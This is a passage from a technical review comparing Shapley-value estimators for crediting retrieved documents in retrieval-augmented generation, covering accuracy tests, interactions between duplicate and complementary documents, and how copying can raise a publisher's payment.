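With 100 evaluations, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite both had a correlation above 0.95 with the exact values. Their Kendall's tau was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. A tau of 0.7 means that two rankings order 85% of document pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.6 means 80%. For Mistral, the weakest combination of method and budget on BioASQ had a correlation of about 0.8 and a tau of about 0.5. The weakest on Natural Questions had a correlation of about 0.7 and a tau of about 0.4.

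Finding the single most important document was easier. Precision@1 was around 0.8 for most methods, compared with 0.1 for guessing. For the three best methods, precision fell only slightly between k = 1 and k = 5. Beta Shapley barely improved with more evaluations, and its Precision@3 fell, probably because it estimates a different quantity.

ContextCite also estimates Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values, so its strong results suggest that the two rank these documents similarly. TMC-Shapley's third place applies only to small budgets. Chen and colleagues use 50 orders by default, which would cover roughly 300 distinct subsets of ten documents.

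Nematov and colleagues describe their reported correlation as one between ranks, but they almost certainly correlated the scores themselves. With ten documents and no ties, an average rank correlation of 0.95 would require a tau of at least 0.82, which is higher than any tau in their plots. A few documents with large values dominate a correlation between scores, whereas tau gives every pair equal weight, including pairs of documents that contribute almost nothing.

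This makes the taus understate how well the estimators rank the documents that can contribute. An estimator that ranked everything correctly, except for putting the five documents that can't contribute in random order, would have an average tau of 0.78. Much of the remaining disagreement at 100 evaluations could therefore be about the order of those five documents, which doesn't matter.

### The most damaging documents to remove

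In a second experiment, Nematov and colleagues tested whether the scores find the documents that the answer depends on most. For each k from 2 to 5, they checked every group of k documents (45 groups for k = 2, 252 for k = 5) and found the one whose joint removal lowers v the most. Precision@k is the share of a method's top k documents that belong to this group.

The table averages their results over the three models and the four values of k. Guessing would score 0.35.

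| Method | Evaluations | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32, 64, 100 | 0.71, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.76, 0.79, 0.80 |
| ContextCite | 32, 64, 100 | 0.69, 0.74, 0.76 | 0.74, 0.78, 0.79 |
| TMC-Shapley | 32, 64, 100 | 0.65, 0.69, 0.71 | 0.70, 0.74, 0.76 |
| Beta Shapley | 32, 64, 100 | 0.59, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.66 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

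By 64 evaluations, Kernel SHAP was within about 0.01 of exact Shapley. But exact Shapley missed a fifth to a quarter of the most damaging documents, and more evaluations can't recover those. Using Shapley values to find the most damaging documents therefore caused far more error than estimating the values did.

The earlier example with three exact copies of a page shows how exact Shapley values can fail to identify the pair of documents whose removal lowers the score most. Any one copy supplies the same 10 points, so each has a Shapley value of 3.33, while document X always adds 3. Suppose there is also a document Y that always adds 2. Removing two copies does not lower the score because the third remains, whereas removing X and Y lowers it by 5, more than removing any other pair. The top two documents by exact Shapley value are both copies, so Precision@2 is zero.

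Banzhaf values do better on this pair. They rank X first, the copies next and Y last, so their top two are X, which is correct, and a copy, which is not. At k = 3, exact Shapley values do better because they correctly identify the three copies as the most damaging group, while Banzhaf values pick X and two copies. No single ranking can be right at both sizes, because the most damaging pair and the most damaging three have no document in common.

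An estimate can score higher than exact Shapley values in this experiment, either because it estimates a different quantity or because a sampling error happens to move a document in the right direction. With 100 evaluations, Kernel SHAP or ContextCite scored higher than exact Shapley in 13 of 48 comparisons and tied in 11. The largest gap was 0.74 against 0.70, for ContextCite with Qwen on Natural Questions at k = 3. Each figure is based on only 100 questions, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

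Leave-one-out would be perfect at k = 1 by definition. It still did fairly well at k = 2 on BioASQ, where with Llama it scored 0.76 using 11 evaluations, while TMC-Shapley scored 0.72 using 100. At k = 5 on Natural Questions, leave-one-out averaged 0.60, not much better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

Exact Shapley values had a mean precision of 0.77 on Natural Questions at both k = 2 and k = 5, although the precision expected from guessing rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Nematov and colleagues suggest that precision does not rise with k because extra documents distract the model. Overlap between documents is a simpler explanation, since it can make the most damaging group of documents change completely from one size to the next.

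### Eight reviews and graded summaries

Ye and Yoganarasimhan compared plain permutation sampling, TMC-Shapley and Kernel SHAP on their stored grades for every subset of eight product reviews. They ran each estimator ten times at several budgets and measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between an estimated score and the exact one. The average exact score was 1.08 points.

TMC-Shapley had the lowest error of the three. At small budgets, apparently a few dozen subsets or fewer, all three had errors above 0.4, or nearly 40% of the average score. With more than about 180 of the 255 nonempty subsets, they performed similarly. Results from both permutation methods varied widely between runs, while those from Kernel SHAP were somewhat steadier.

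An error of 0.4 is larger than the mean error from dividing the full summary's grade equally among the eight reviews, which was 0.33 and took one evaluation. Exact Shapley values sum to the same grade, so an equal split gives each review the average value for its question, and its error is the typical distance between a review's value and that average. An estimator with an error above 0.4 is therefore off by more than the reviews typically differ from their average.

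The comparison depends on how one measures error, though. Ye and Yoganarasimhan also tested a split in proportion to each review's relevance to the question. Its mean absolute error was 0.34, about the same as for the equal split, but its percentage error was 32%, compared with 158% for the equal split. Percentage error becomes very large when a split overvalues a review that is worth almost nothing.

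Part of the error at small budgets probably comes from noise in the grades. Based on the variance test, chance alone gives a stored grade a variance of about 0.16. A marginal contribution is the difference between two grades, so noise alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.56. Averaging over eight random orders would leave an error of about 0.2 even if every review always added the same amount.

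Storing the grades makes this noise permanent, and it then affects an estimator like irregular interactions among the reviews. The exact values average over all the stored grades, but an estimate uses only some of them. A log-probability has almost no such noise, which may be one reason the estimators did better on ten documents than on eight reviews, as far as such different measures can be compared.

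### Six sources and a count of tokens

Patel and colleagues used the generic estimators as baselines for their own method, MaxShapley, which scores how well each source supports each point in the answer. They tested 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which both require combining facts from several documents, and 95 from MS MARCO. Each question had six sources, so exact calculation needed 64 subsets. Their main model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

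Kernel SHAP was the strongest baseline, ahead of leave-one-out, permutation sampling with and without reversed orders, and a method that measures how far the generated text shifts when a source is missing. On MuSiQue, MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required. To match MaxShapley's agreement with human relevance labels, Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley, or about 80% of what exact calculation required. Permutation sampling needed 15 to 20 times as many tokens as MaxShapley, so it could use more than evaluating every subset.

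MaxShapley's agreement with the exact ranking, measured by tau, was just above 0.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Kernel SHAP needed seven to nine times as many tokens to match it, or roughly 40% to 50% of the tokens used by exact calculation. This is a weak result for an estimator that could evaluate about half of all the subsets.

Part of the reason is that the estimators, unlike the exact calculation, evaluated a subset again whenever its documents came in a new order. Twenty random orders of six documents pass through about 48 distinct subsets but about 98 distinct sequences, so permutation sampling used roughly twice as many evaluations as it needed.

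The estimators may also have used different grades from the exact calculation. Patel and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including writing and grading the answers, and the separate caches suggest that each method had its own grades. If so, even an estimator that evaluated all 64 subsets would not reproduce the exact ranking perfectly, and the measured tau would reflect both sampling error and noise in v.

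Leave-one-out needed little computation but did poorly. Its Jaccard index on HotpotQA was 0.52. The index is the number of sources both highly scored and labeled relevant, divided by the number that are either. Removing single sentences and averaging the effects within each source lowered the index to 0.26 and used more than three times as many tokens.

However, human labels record whether a source is relevant to the question, which can differ from how much it raised the grade. Agreement with the labels therefore does not test how accurately a method estimates Shapley values. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley's scores matched the labels better than exact Shapley values did.

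### Why the rankings differ

The results conflict less than the summary table suggests. They disagree only on whether truncation can make permutation sampling more accurate than Kernel SHAP, which it did with the reviews but not with the ten documents. Patel and colleagues tested permutation sampling only without truncation, so their results don't contradict TMC-Shapley's lead on graded summaries. Tests on tabular data, such as those in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, also tend to favor regression over plain permutation sampling.

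No study has isolated the cause, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

Truncation works best when a few documents bring v close to its final value, and grades may reach that point quickly because they have a maximum. Suppose a summary of any one review earns 7 points, any two earn 9, and three or more earn 10. A review then adds 7 points if it comes first in an order, 2 if it comes second, 1 if it comes third and nothing after that. With eight reviews, each has a Shapley value of (7 + 2 + 1)/8 = 1.25.

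With a budget of 50 distinct subsets, permutation sampling completes about eight orders, and a score has a standard error of 0.81. TMC-Shapley stops after three reviews in each order and often repeats the same small subsets, so the budget covers about 30 orders and the standard error falls to 0.42. Stopping early introduces no bias because the skipped reviews add nothing. Kernel SHAP does not benefit in this way, and its linear model fits this pattern badly, predicting 1.25 points for a review on its own instead of 7.

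The log-probability of an answer can also level off, but perhaps later, because a long answer may take different words from different documents. If so, truncation would save less computation in the tests on ten documents.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tried eight tolerances for TMC-Shapley, from 0.1 to 3, and chose 0.5 as the best balance between accuracy and computation. They apparently tuned it on the same 48 questions they used for the comparison. Choosing one setting from eight can't cause much overfitting, and the ranking of the methods was the same when they split the questions into two halves. Still, someone without exact values would have to guess the tolerance. Nematov and colleagues don't report their tolerance. If it was very small compared with the range of the log-probabilities, their TMC-Shapley was close to plain permutation sampling.

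Ye and Yoganarasimhan describe their program as stopping when the grade is within the tolerance of the highest possible grade, 10, rather than of v(all). The full sets of reviews averaged about 8.7 points (eight times 1.08). If the program works that way, it could seldom have stopped early on some questions, which makes it harder to attribute the whole advantage to truncation.

The Kernel SHAP implementation came from the SHAP package and used an L1 penalty for numerical stability. This penalty can set small scores to zero. Under the package's older default, that could happen when fewer than about 51 of the 256 subsets were sampled, the range where the errors were largest.

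Setting values to zero would cause more error with the reviews than with the ten documents. Five of the ten documents had nothing to contribute, so setting their values to zero would do little harm. The eight reviews were the most relevant available, and most of them probably added something. In the earlier example about a game controller, the three lowest-scoring reviews were worth 0.59, 0.53 and 0.17. If the penalty set these values to zero, their combined 1.29 points would be added to the other five reviews, and the mean absolute error would be 0.32 even if the fit were otherwise perfect.

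The tests on reviews don't count repeated evaluations of the same subset. This helps permutation sampling, especially with truncated orders, which keep returning to the same small subsets. Counting tokens, as in the tests on six sources, puts permutation sampling at a disadvantage. With ten documents and 100 evaluations, whether repeats count makes little difference to the number of complete orders.

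A penalty that sets low scores to zero can add substantially to the mean absolute error while leaving the top of the ranking intact. The same Kernel SHAP estimates could therefore look better when researchers compare rankings than when they compare the sizes of the scores.

Anyone with the stored values of v from both studies could test these explanations without further model runs. They could run the same programs on both sets, with the L1 penalty and truncation turned on and off, and report the error in the rankings and the sizes. The L1 penalty seems the easiest explanation to test, since doing so requires changing one setting.

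### What agreement between rankings hides

An estimator can rank documents correctly but give them scores far from the exact values. The exact scores of the eight controller reviews are 1.83, 1.61, 1.58, 1.44, 1.25, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.17. Suppose an estimator returned 4.00, 2.00, 1.20, 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the same reviews. Both sets sum to 9, and Kendall's tau between them is 1, the maximum. But the estimator gives the top review 44% of the credit instead of 20%, and its mean absolute error is 0.64, almost twice an equal split's mean absolute error over the whole test.

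An equal split gives no ranking, yet its mean error was lower than that of the three estimators at small budgets. The tests on ten documents are useful to an engineer who needs a ranking to find the document behind an answer. They provide little evidence for a platform that needs the sizes of the values to divide money among publishers.

The correlation of 0.95 doesn't fill this gap. Doubling every score or adding the same number to each leaves the correlation unchanged. Kernel SHAP's scores have the right total by construction, but ContextCite's may not, and a high correlation wouldn't reveal the difference. It also wouldn't reliably show whether a document with a small score slightly helped or harmed the answer.

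Small errors can also make a ranking look worse than it is. The second- and third-highest controller reviews differ by only 0.03 points, so a tiny error can swap them and lower tau. When Patel and colleagues set tiny baseline scores to zero, tau between MaxShapley and exact Shapley values rose by 0.11 in one test, although agreement with the human labels hardly changed. Presumably, many of the differences this removed were between sources that contributed almost nothing.

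Such tests would be easier to interpret if papers reported the mean absolute error alongside the average score and the error of an equal split. For payments, the error in each document's share of the total would be even more useful.

### From ten short documents to fifty long ones

Nobody can repeat these tests with 50 documents, which have about 1.1 quadrillion subsets. At half a cent per subset, exact values for one question would cost more than $5 trillion. For a test with 30 documents, Ye and Yoganarasimhan had to make up the Shapley values and simulate the grades. Such a test can check whether a program works, but its results depend on how the researchers assume documents interact.

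The budgets in the three studies also covered a large share of the subsets. One hundred evaluations cover about 10% of the subsets of ten documents, and on the reviews, the methods had similar errors only when about 70% of the subsets were evaluated. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* gives a rule of thumb of ten evaluations per document, which would be 500 evaluations for 50 documents. It also warns that Kernel SHAP becomes substantially less accurate with few evaluations.

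Five hundred evaluations are enough for only about ten complete random orders of 50 documents, so a given document has an 82% chance of not coming first in any of them. Kernel SHAP would also cover a smaller share of its total weight. The subsets with one document, or with all but one, carry 39% of that weight for ten documents but only 23% for 50. Kernel SHAP would evaluate almost none of the other subsets of the 50 documents, which carry the rest of the weight.

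The estimates could still be good if only a few of the 50 documents matter and they interact little, because a regression could then find them. But the tests on six to ten documents can't show how often that happens. A larger set is more likely to contain several copies of the same fact, or chains of documents that are useful only together.

Even the accuracy measures aren't comparable across different numbers of documents. Suppose an estimator correctly ranks the five useful documents out of 50 and orders the other 45, whose values are all close to zero, at random. Its tau would average only 0.19, although it would have found everything a user wants to know. With five useful documents out of ten, an equally good estimate would average 0.78.

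Document length adds further uncertainty. The reviews in the controller example are a sentence or two long, and each makes at most a few points. A long report may support several parts of an answer and overlap with different documents on each part. Removing it also shortens the prompt considerably, so the change in v includes any effect of prompt length on how well the model uses the remaining text.

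Longer documents also increase the number of tokens each evaluation uses. When Patel and colleagues increased the number of sources, each additional source raised Kernel SHAP's token use by more than the one before, because the program evaluated more subsets and each subset contained more text. A number of evaluations that is practical for six snippets could require too many tokens for 50 reports.

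## Duplicate, complementary and interdependent documents

Evaluating every subset removes sampling error, but exact Shapley values can still mislead when documents repeat or depend on each other. Nematov and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, using their questions about invented facts. They wrote 20 for each of three relations between two key documents:

- **Duplicates:** either document answers the question. Two documents might both report sunny weather in the fictional Suvsambil.
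- **Complementary documents:** each supplies a different part of the answer, such as one of two people's jobs.
- **Two-step questions:** one document leads to the other. To find the weather in Suvsambil's capital, the model needs one document that names the capital and another with that city's weather.

Each question came with two key documents followed by eight unhelpful ones. The model answered once with the documents in this order and once with the key documents swapped. A judge accepted 85% to 100% of the answers as correct for every model and relation, so wrong answers can't explain much of the results below.

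### Why the first duplicate scores higher

Nematov and colleagues found that the first of two duplicate documents in the prompt got the higher score. When they swapped the documents, the other one got the higher score. The exact Shapley values showed the same pattern, so sampling did not cause it.

Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but the answer changed along with the document order. In their example, about the traditional greeting in Blimpton, one document describes "touching elbows while saying" a phrase, and the other describes an "elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by" the same phrase. The model copied the wording of whichever document came first. Since v is the log-probability of that exact answer, the document with matching wording raises v more.

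Wording can have a very large effect. With the second document placed first, the highest leave-one-out score was about 30, so removing one document made the sentence roughly ten trillion times less likely, although the remaining document stated the same facts. Documents that a reader would consider duplicates are therefore not duplicates under this value function in this case.

Swapping the documents and recalculating their scores for the original answer would separate the two explanations. If the higher score stayed with the document whose wording the model had copied, wording would be the main cause. If it moved to the document now in first place, position would be the main cause.

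Whether the higher score is a mistake depends on what the score is used for. An engineer tracing the source of a sentence should want the document the model copied to score higher, but a publisher whose page loses money because the retriever listed it second has a reasonable complaint. Shuffling the documents before each run would spread the advantage of position among them, and grading answers by meaning would reduce the effect of wording.

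Complementary documents caused less trouble. Every method gave high scores to both, although the first again had some advantage.

### The first step of a two-step question

On two-step questions, every method, including exact Shapley, gave much more credit to the document that states the answer than to the one that leads to it. Swapping the documents made no difference, and the pattern held on average for all three models.

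The printed example asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document says that Lyra Vael is the most popular actor, and the other says that Vael earns about 50 million Credits per major project. The model's answer gives both the name and the salary. The salary document contains both, so it can make most of the answer's tokens likely without the other document. A model given only the salary document will probably answer with Vael's name and salary, even though the document doesn't establish that Vael is the most popular actor, because it gives no other actor's salary.

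Suppose the actor document alone raises v by 4, the salary document alone raises it by 15, and the two together raise it by 20. The actor document's Shapley value is then 4.5, the average of the 4 it adds alone and the 5 it adds when the salary document is already present. The salary document's Shapley value is 15.5.

In the earlier film example, the two documents are worth 10 together and nothing separately, so each gets 5. Nematov and colleagues had this kind of game in mind, since they describe the key documents as having no value individually, but their value function produces a different game. The Shapley formula divides the credit correctly in both games, so the problem is what v measures.

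Using log-probability probably makes the imbalance worse. In the weather example, another document says the weather in Tentak, a different city, is cloudy. Suppose that without the document naming the capital, the model chooses evenly between the two forecasts, so "sunny" has a probability of 0.5. With both key documents the probability is close to 1, and without the right forecast it is 0.001. On the log scale, the document naming the capital gets 5% of the credit, because removing it only halves the probability. With plain probability as v, it gets 25%. If the prompt contained forecasts for ten cities instead of two, it would get 17% on the log scale and 45% with plain probability.

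Nematov and colleagues argue that an ideal method would give both documents high scores. That is right if the scores are meant to identify the documents a reader needs in order to check the answer. But if the model would have written the same sentence from the salary document alone, a low score for the other document accurately describes its effect on the model.

### Can the values tell the relations apart?

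Nematov and colleagues also remark that one cannot distinguish duplicates from complementary documents by their utility values. This is true when each document has a single score. The table shows three different ways in which two documents can be worth 10 together, and the Shapley values are the same in all three.

| Relation | Each alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out score of each | Interaction |
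|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| Separate parts of the answer | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | +10 |

The subset values do distinguish these cases. The last column is the value of both documents together minus the sum of their separate values. It is negative when the documents overlap and positive when each makes the other more useful. Calculating exact Shapley values already produces the numbers needed for this.

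A document's leave-one-out score and Shapley value can be enough to tell these relations apart. If only two documents matter, the leave-one-out score of each minus its Shapley value is half the interaction between them. Nematov and colleagues plot one question for each relation, and their plots fit this pattern. For the duplicates, the highest leave-one-out scores in the two orders were roughly 10 and 30, well below the highest Shapley values of about 40 and 50. For the complementary documents, they were about 40 and 60, compared with about 60 for Shapley in both orders. For the two-step question, leave-one-out was higher, at about 80 compared with 70. Three questions are too few to set a reliable threshold.

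### The Shapley interaction index

With more than two documents, the interaction between a pair can depend on which others are present. For documents i and j and a subset S that contains neither, the interaction is:

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is how much more i adds to S when j is already there. The pairwise Shapley interaction index averages it over all such subsets:

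I(i, j) = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ(S)

As in the Shapley value, every subset size gets the same total weight. In the three-document example, S can be empty or contain the third document, and each case has a weight of 1/2:

- For A and B, Δ is 7 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −5 without C and 10 − 9 − 9 + 2 = −6 with it, so the index is −5.5.
- For A and C, Δ is 9 − 6 − 2 + 0 = 1 without B and 10 − 7 − 9 + 6 = 0 with it, so the index is +0.5.

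The index also equals the change in one document's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. A's Shapley value is 6.5 if B is never in the prompt and 1 if B always is, a change of −5.5. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which measures interactions between parts of images and words, has an extra factor of 1/2 in its formula, so it would give −2.75 and +0.25.

Search systems usually judge redundancy by comparing texts. Koopman (2026) explains in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that they use similarity in wording or meaning as a substitute because a retriever can't detect which documents lead to a correct answer. The index instead measures how the documents affect the model. But a negative index can mean conflict as well as overlap. The outdated and current price lists discussed earlier are worth 5 and 10 separately and 8 together, so their index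 is −7. The pair is worth less than the better document alone, which wouldn't happen with harmless duplicates.

Ten documents form 45 pairs. Extending leave-one-out to also remove every pair takes only 56 evaluations in total and gives Δ for each pair with the other eight documents present. This would find A and B, but it would miss three exact copies of a page, because removing any two leaves the third. The full index includes smaller subsets, where the overlap among three copies appears.

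In slides on the same experiments, Nematov and colleagues suggest using Shapley interactions for documents that the scores undervalue. Interactions can reveal a dependence that single-document scores hide, but they are computed from the same v. With the numbers assumed above for the actor and salary documents, the interaction is 20 − 4 − 15 = +1, so the documents would look almost independent. This is because both contain the actor's name, and that overlap nearly cancels the benefit of combining the two facts.

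### Finding interactions in long prompts

Older methods for estimating interactions list every possible group of inputs up to a chosen size, which becomes impractical beyond about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles up to about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few groups matter. It represents v as a sum of Fourier terms, like those in OddSHAP, with one term for each group of inputs.

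SPEX chooses which inputs to remove so that the results combine all the terms into a few hundred totals. If a total contains only one large term, further runs with shifted removal patterns change the total's sign in a way that identifies the inputs in that term. SPEX decodes these sign changes with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. It then subtracts the term and looks for the next one.

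On one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX also recovered more of the human-marked sentences than two older interaction methods did on prompts short enough for all three to run.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by also using the fact that when a group of inputs interacts strongly, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one input from a strong group were also among the strongest.

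ProxySPEX has three main steps:

1. Run the model on randomly chosen subsets of the inputs.
2. Fit a collection of decision trees to the results, since trees are good at learning interactions that build on smaller ones.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.

The tests of ProxySPEX used 2 to 8 times n × log₂(n) runs for n inputs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX predicted the effects of new removals about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, the kind of linear fit that ContextCite uses. ProxySPEX kept improving as runs were added, but LASSO stopped. ProxySPEX's predictions are less reliable when a large group interacts strongly but the smaller groups inside it don't.

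The fitted terms also help to find the group of inputs whose joint removal changes the output most, a group that exact Shapley values often missed. Butler and colleagues search the fitted model separately for each group size, without running the language model again. Removing the inputs they found changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by LASSO.

For ten whole documents, the ProxySPEX formula gives about 70 to 270 runs, but Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX only on inputs with at least 60 parts. SPEX with its published settings would need more than 10,000 runs, while evaluating all 1,024 subsets gives every interaction exactly. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents a more recent method that also uses a proxy model.

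### Should copies share the credit?

By symmetry, the Shapley value gives equal credit to exact copies. This seems fair if two publishers independently reported the same fact, since either page would have been enough, but less fair if one publisher copied the other's reporting. The value function measures only how well the model answers, not who published first.

Sharing credit among copies can also mislead an engineer who looks only at the top score. If a page worth 10 points appears four times, each copy gets 2.5 and ranks below an unrelated document worth 3, although the page's content matters far more. Adding the copies' Shapley values would show the content's importance, but this requires knowing which documents are copies.

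There is also a case for paying more when several sources agree, because agreement can make a disputed claim more credible. Patel and colleagues value a point supported by t sources at 1 + λ(t − 1), with λ between 0 and 1, and divide this value equally among the sources. At λ = 0, further sources add nothing, and at λ = 1, each adds as much as the first.

This bonus makes copying more profitable. Suppose two publishers each have one page supporting a claim and λ is 0.5. The claim is worth 1.5 and each publisher gets 0.75. If one of them adds a copy that the system treats as an independent source, the claim is worth 2, and that publisher gets 1.33 for its two pages. Patel and colleagues therefore warn that the system may need to remove or cluster copies, syndicated articles and light rewrites first, or cap the bonus.

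### What a publisher gains by submitting copies

Copying can raise a publisher's payment even without a bonus for agreement. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study players who copy their own resources and pose as several players. They assume that a copy adds nothing when the original or another copy is present, and that every player's contributions shrink as the subset grows. They prove that, under these assumptions, adding one copy never lowers the player's total Shapley value and can raise it.

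In a random order, only the first copy to arrive adds anything. With more copies, the first is likely to arrive earlier, when it adds more. In an example from Han and colleagues, a player adds 3 when first, 2 on average when second and 1 when third. Its Shapley value is 2, but adding one copy raises the combined value of the two to 2.33.

The table shows what happens in the three-document example if A's publisher submits exact copies and the retriever returns them all alongside B and C.

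| Copies of A, including the original | A's publisher | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 5.29 | 1.86 | 2.86 |
| Very many | close to 6 | close to 1 | close to 3 |

The answer is worth 10 points throughout. Most of the points that A's publisher gains come from B, the near-duplicate, and the publisher's total approaches the 6 points that A is worth alone. In practice the publisher could gain more, because copies might also push competing pages out of the retrieved set.

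Copying a document lowers its publisher's total credit when the document is useful mainly in combination with others. In the film example, if the publisher of the document naming the director adds a copy, its two documents get 3.33 in total instead of 5, and the birthplace document gets 6.67. With two copies, it is more likely that at least one comes before the birthplace document in a random ordering, where it adds nothing and the birthplace document then gets all the credit.

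Banzhaf values are more resistant to copying. Han and colleagues prove that one extra copy leaves the publisher's total unchanged, and by their formula a second reduces it to three quarters of the original. Leave-one-out removes the incentive to copy, since both copies score zero, but it would also pay nothing to two honest publishers with the same text.

Banzhaf values protect less against copying if a platform divides a fixed budget in proportion to the scores, as Patel and colleagues suggest for scores in general. In the three-document example, adding one copy of A leaves its publisher's total at 3.75 but lowers B's value from 3.75 to 2.38, so the publisher's share of the budget rises from 37% to 42%.

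Treating all copies from one publisher as a single document would restore the original Shapley values in the table. But the platform would have to recognize copies submitted under different names, and a publisher could make that harder by rewording each one.

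## Grouping documents or scoring claims to avoid most evaluations

Treating copies as a single document also saves computation, because each document removed halves the number of subsets. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's Cluster Shapley extends this to similar documents by grouping them and calculating exact values for the groups. MaxShapley, from Patel and colleagues, replaces v with a simpler function whose Shapley values follow from a short formula. Both methods calculate exact Shapley values for a game that differs from the original.

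### How Cluster Shapley works

The method has four steps:

1. For each document, a language model extracts the text relevant to the question. An embedding model turns the extract into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A program groups the documents so that no two in the same group are further apart than a chosen diameter. The distance between two documents is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, which makes it 0 for identical extracts and close to 1 for unrelated ones.
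3. The program joins the texts in each group into one long document and calculates exact Shapley values with the groups as players.
4. It splits each group's value equally among the group's members.

Cluster Shapley with a diameter of 0.05 puts the eight reviews of the game controller into six groups, which leaves 63 nonempty subsets to evaluate instead of 255. Two reviews that praise the low price and say little about quality are in the same group. Their exact values are 0.59 and 0.53, and Cluster Shapley gives each 0.58. The mean absolute error over all eight reviews is 0.04.

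DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, can put distant documents in the same group because it links any two documents within a given radius and then follows the chain of links. Ye and Yoganarasimhan rerun it with a radius 5% smaller each time until no group exceeds the diameter limit. When they used ordinary DBSCAN, Cluster Shapley did worse than TMC-Shapley and Kernel SHAP at budgets above 60 subsets.

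### What grouping does to the scores

Grouping can change the scores even when the members of a group are interchangeable. In the three-document example, suppose the program groups the near-duplicates A and B. The pair adds 7 when it comes first and 8 when it comes after C, so its value is the average, 7.5, or 3.75 for each document. C adds 2 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so it gets 2.5. Without grouping, the exact values are 3.67 for A and B and 2.67 for C. Grouping lowers C's score because C now comes first in half of the orders instead of a third, and it adds least when it comes first.

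Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the gap between a group's value and the sum of its members' exact values the aggregation term. They write that this term is zero for a document alone in its group, but C shows otherwise. The term is guaranteed to be zero only when every document has its own group or all documents share one.

Their main theorem makes no assumption about v. It splits a document's error into the error from grouping and, if the program only estimates the group values, the error of that estimate divided by the number of documents in the group. This helps separate the sources of error, but it doesn't give the size of the grouping error, which can't be calculated without the exact values.

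A second bound is more informative because it rests on a stronger assumption, that replacing a document with another from its group changes v by at most L times the distance between them, whatever else is in the prompt. A document's error from grouping is then at most L times the group's diameter, plus the aggregation term divided by the group's size.

The paper checks the assumption on all 48 questions. For reviews up to 0.4 apart, more than 95% of the replacements fit L = 2.5. The proof needs all of them to fit, and the paper attributes the exceptions to randomness in the grading, although some could be real differences between reviews. Even with L = 2.5, the bound is informative only for tight groups. Its first term is 0.13 at a diameter of 0.05, but at a diameter of 0.4 it is 1.0, nearly as large as the average Shapley value of 1.08.

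### Accuracy compared with free rules

The two simple splits from the tests on reviews, equal and relevance-weighted, require almost no computation. Relevance weighting uses each document's cosine similarity to the question, which the retriever has usually calculated already. Each document's similarity is calculated separately, so five copies of a page would each get full weight.

The table compares both rules with Cluster Shapley on the reviews. Cost is the number of evaluations a method uses, as a share of the 255 that exact calculation needs. The paper adds 0.1 to each exact value in the denominator of the percentage error, so that reviews worth almost nothing don't completely dominate the average.

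| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.33 | 157.9% | 0.00 |
| Relevance weighting | 0.34 | 31.9% | 0.00 |
| Cluster Shapley, diameter 0.70 | 0.23 | 26.5% | 0.02 |
| Cluster Shapley, diameter 0.50 | 0.19 | 21.1% | 0.18 |
| Cluster Shapley, diameter 0.30 | 0.16 | 17.2% | 0.38 |
| Cluster Shapley, diameter 0.20 | 0.09 | 11.9% | 0.60 |
| Cluster Shapley, diameter 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.6% | 0.73 |

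The setting with the fewest evaluations, about five, lowers the percentage error by only 5.4 points compared with relevance weighting, though it lowers the mean absolute error by about a third. These evaluation counts also exclude the extraction step, which takes one short model call per document. Those calls are negligible next to 150 evaluations, but with five evaluations they add eight calls to the roughly 25 for writing and grading summaries.

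Getting the percentage error down to 11.9% still takes 60% of the cost of the exact calculation. That would save roughly 50 cents of the $1.30 a question costs, which hardly seems worth the trouble for an audit. Once the budget passes about 150 subsets, the generic estimators do about as well.

Cluster Shapley is most useful with a few dozen evaluations or fewer, where its mean absolute error is around 0.2 and that of the generic estimators is above 0.4. An error of 0.2 is smaller than the typical change of 0.28 from switching to another summarizer.

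With more documents, the number of evaluations depends on how many groups remain. Thirty documents in 20 groups would still have over a million subsets of groups. The program can then sample random orders of the groups instead of evaluating every subset. On two questions with ten reviews each, sampling had a lower error than exact group values for the same number of evaluations, though the difference was not statistically significant below 170 subsets. The simulated test with 30 documents is weak evidence about grouping because its value function adds the documents' values and some noise, so documents never overlap and grouping causes no systematic aggregation error.

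### Similar texts with different values

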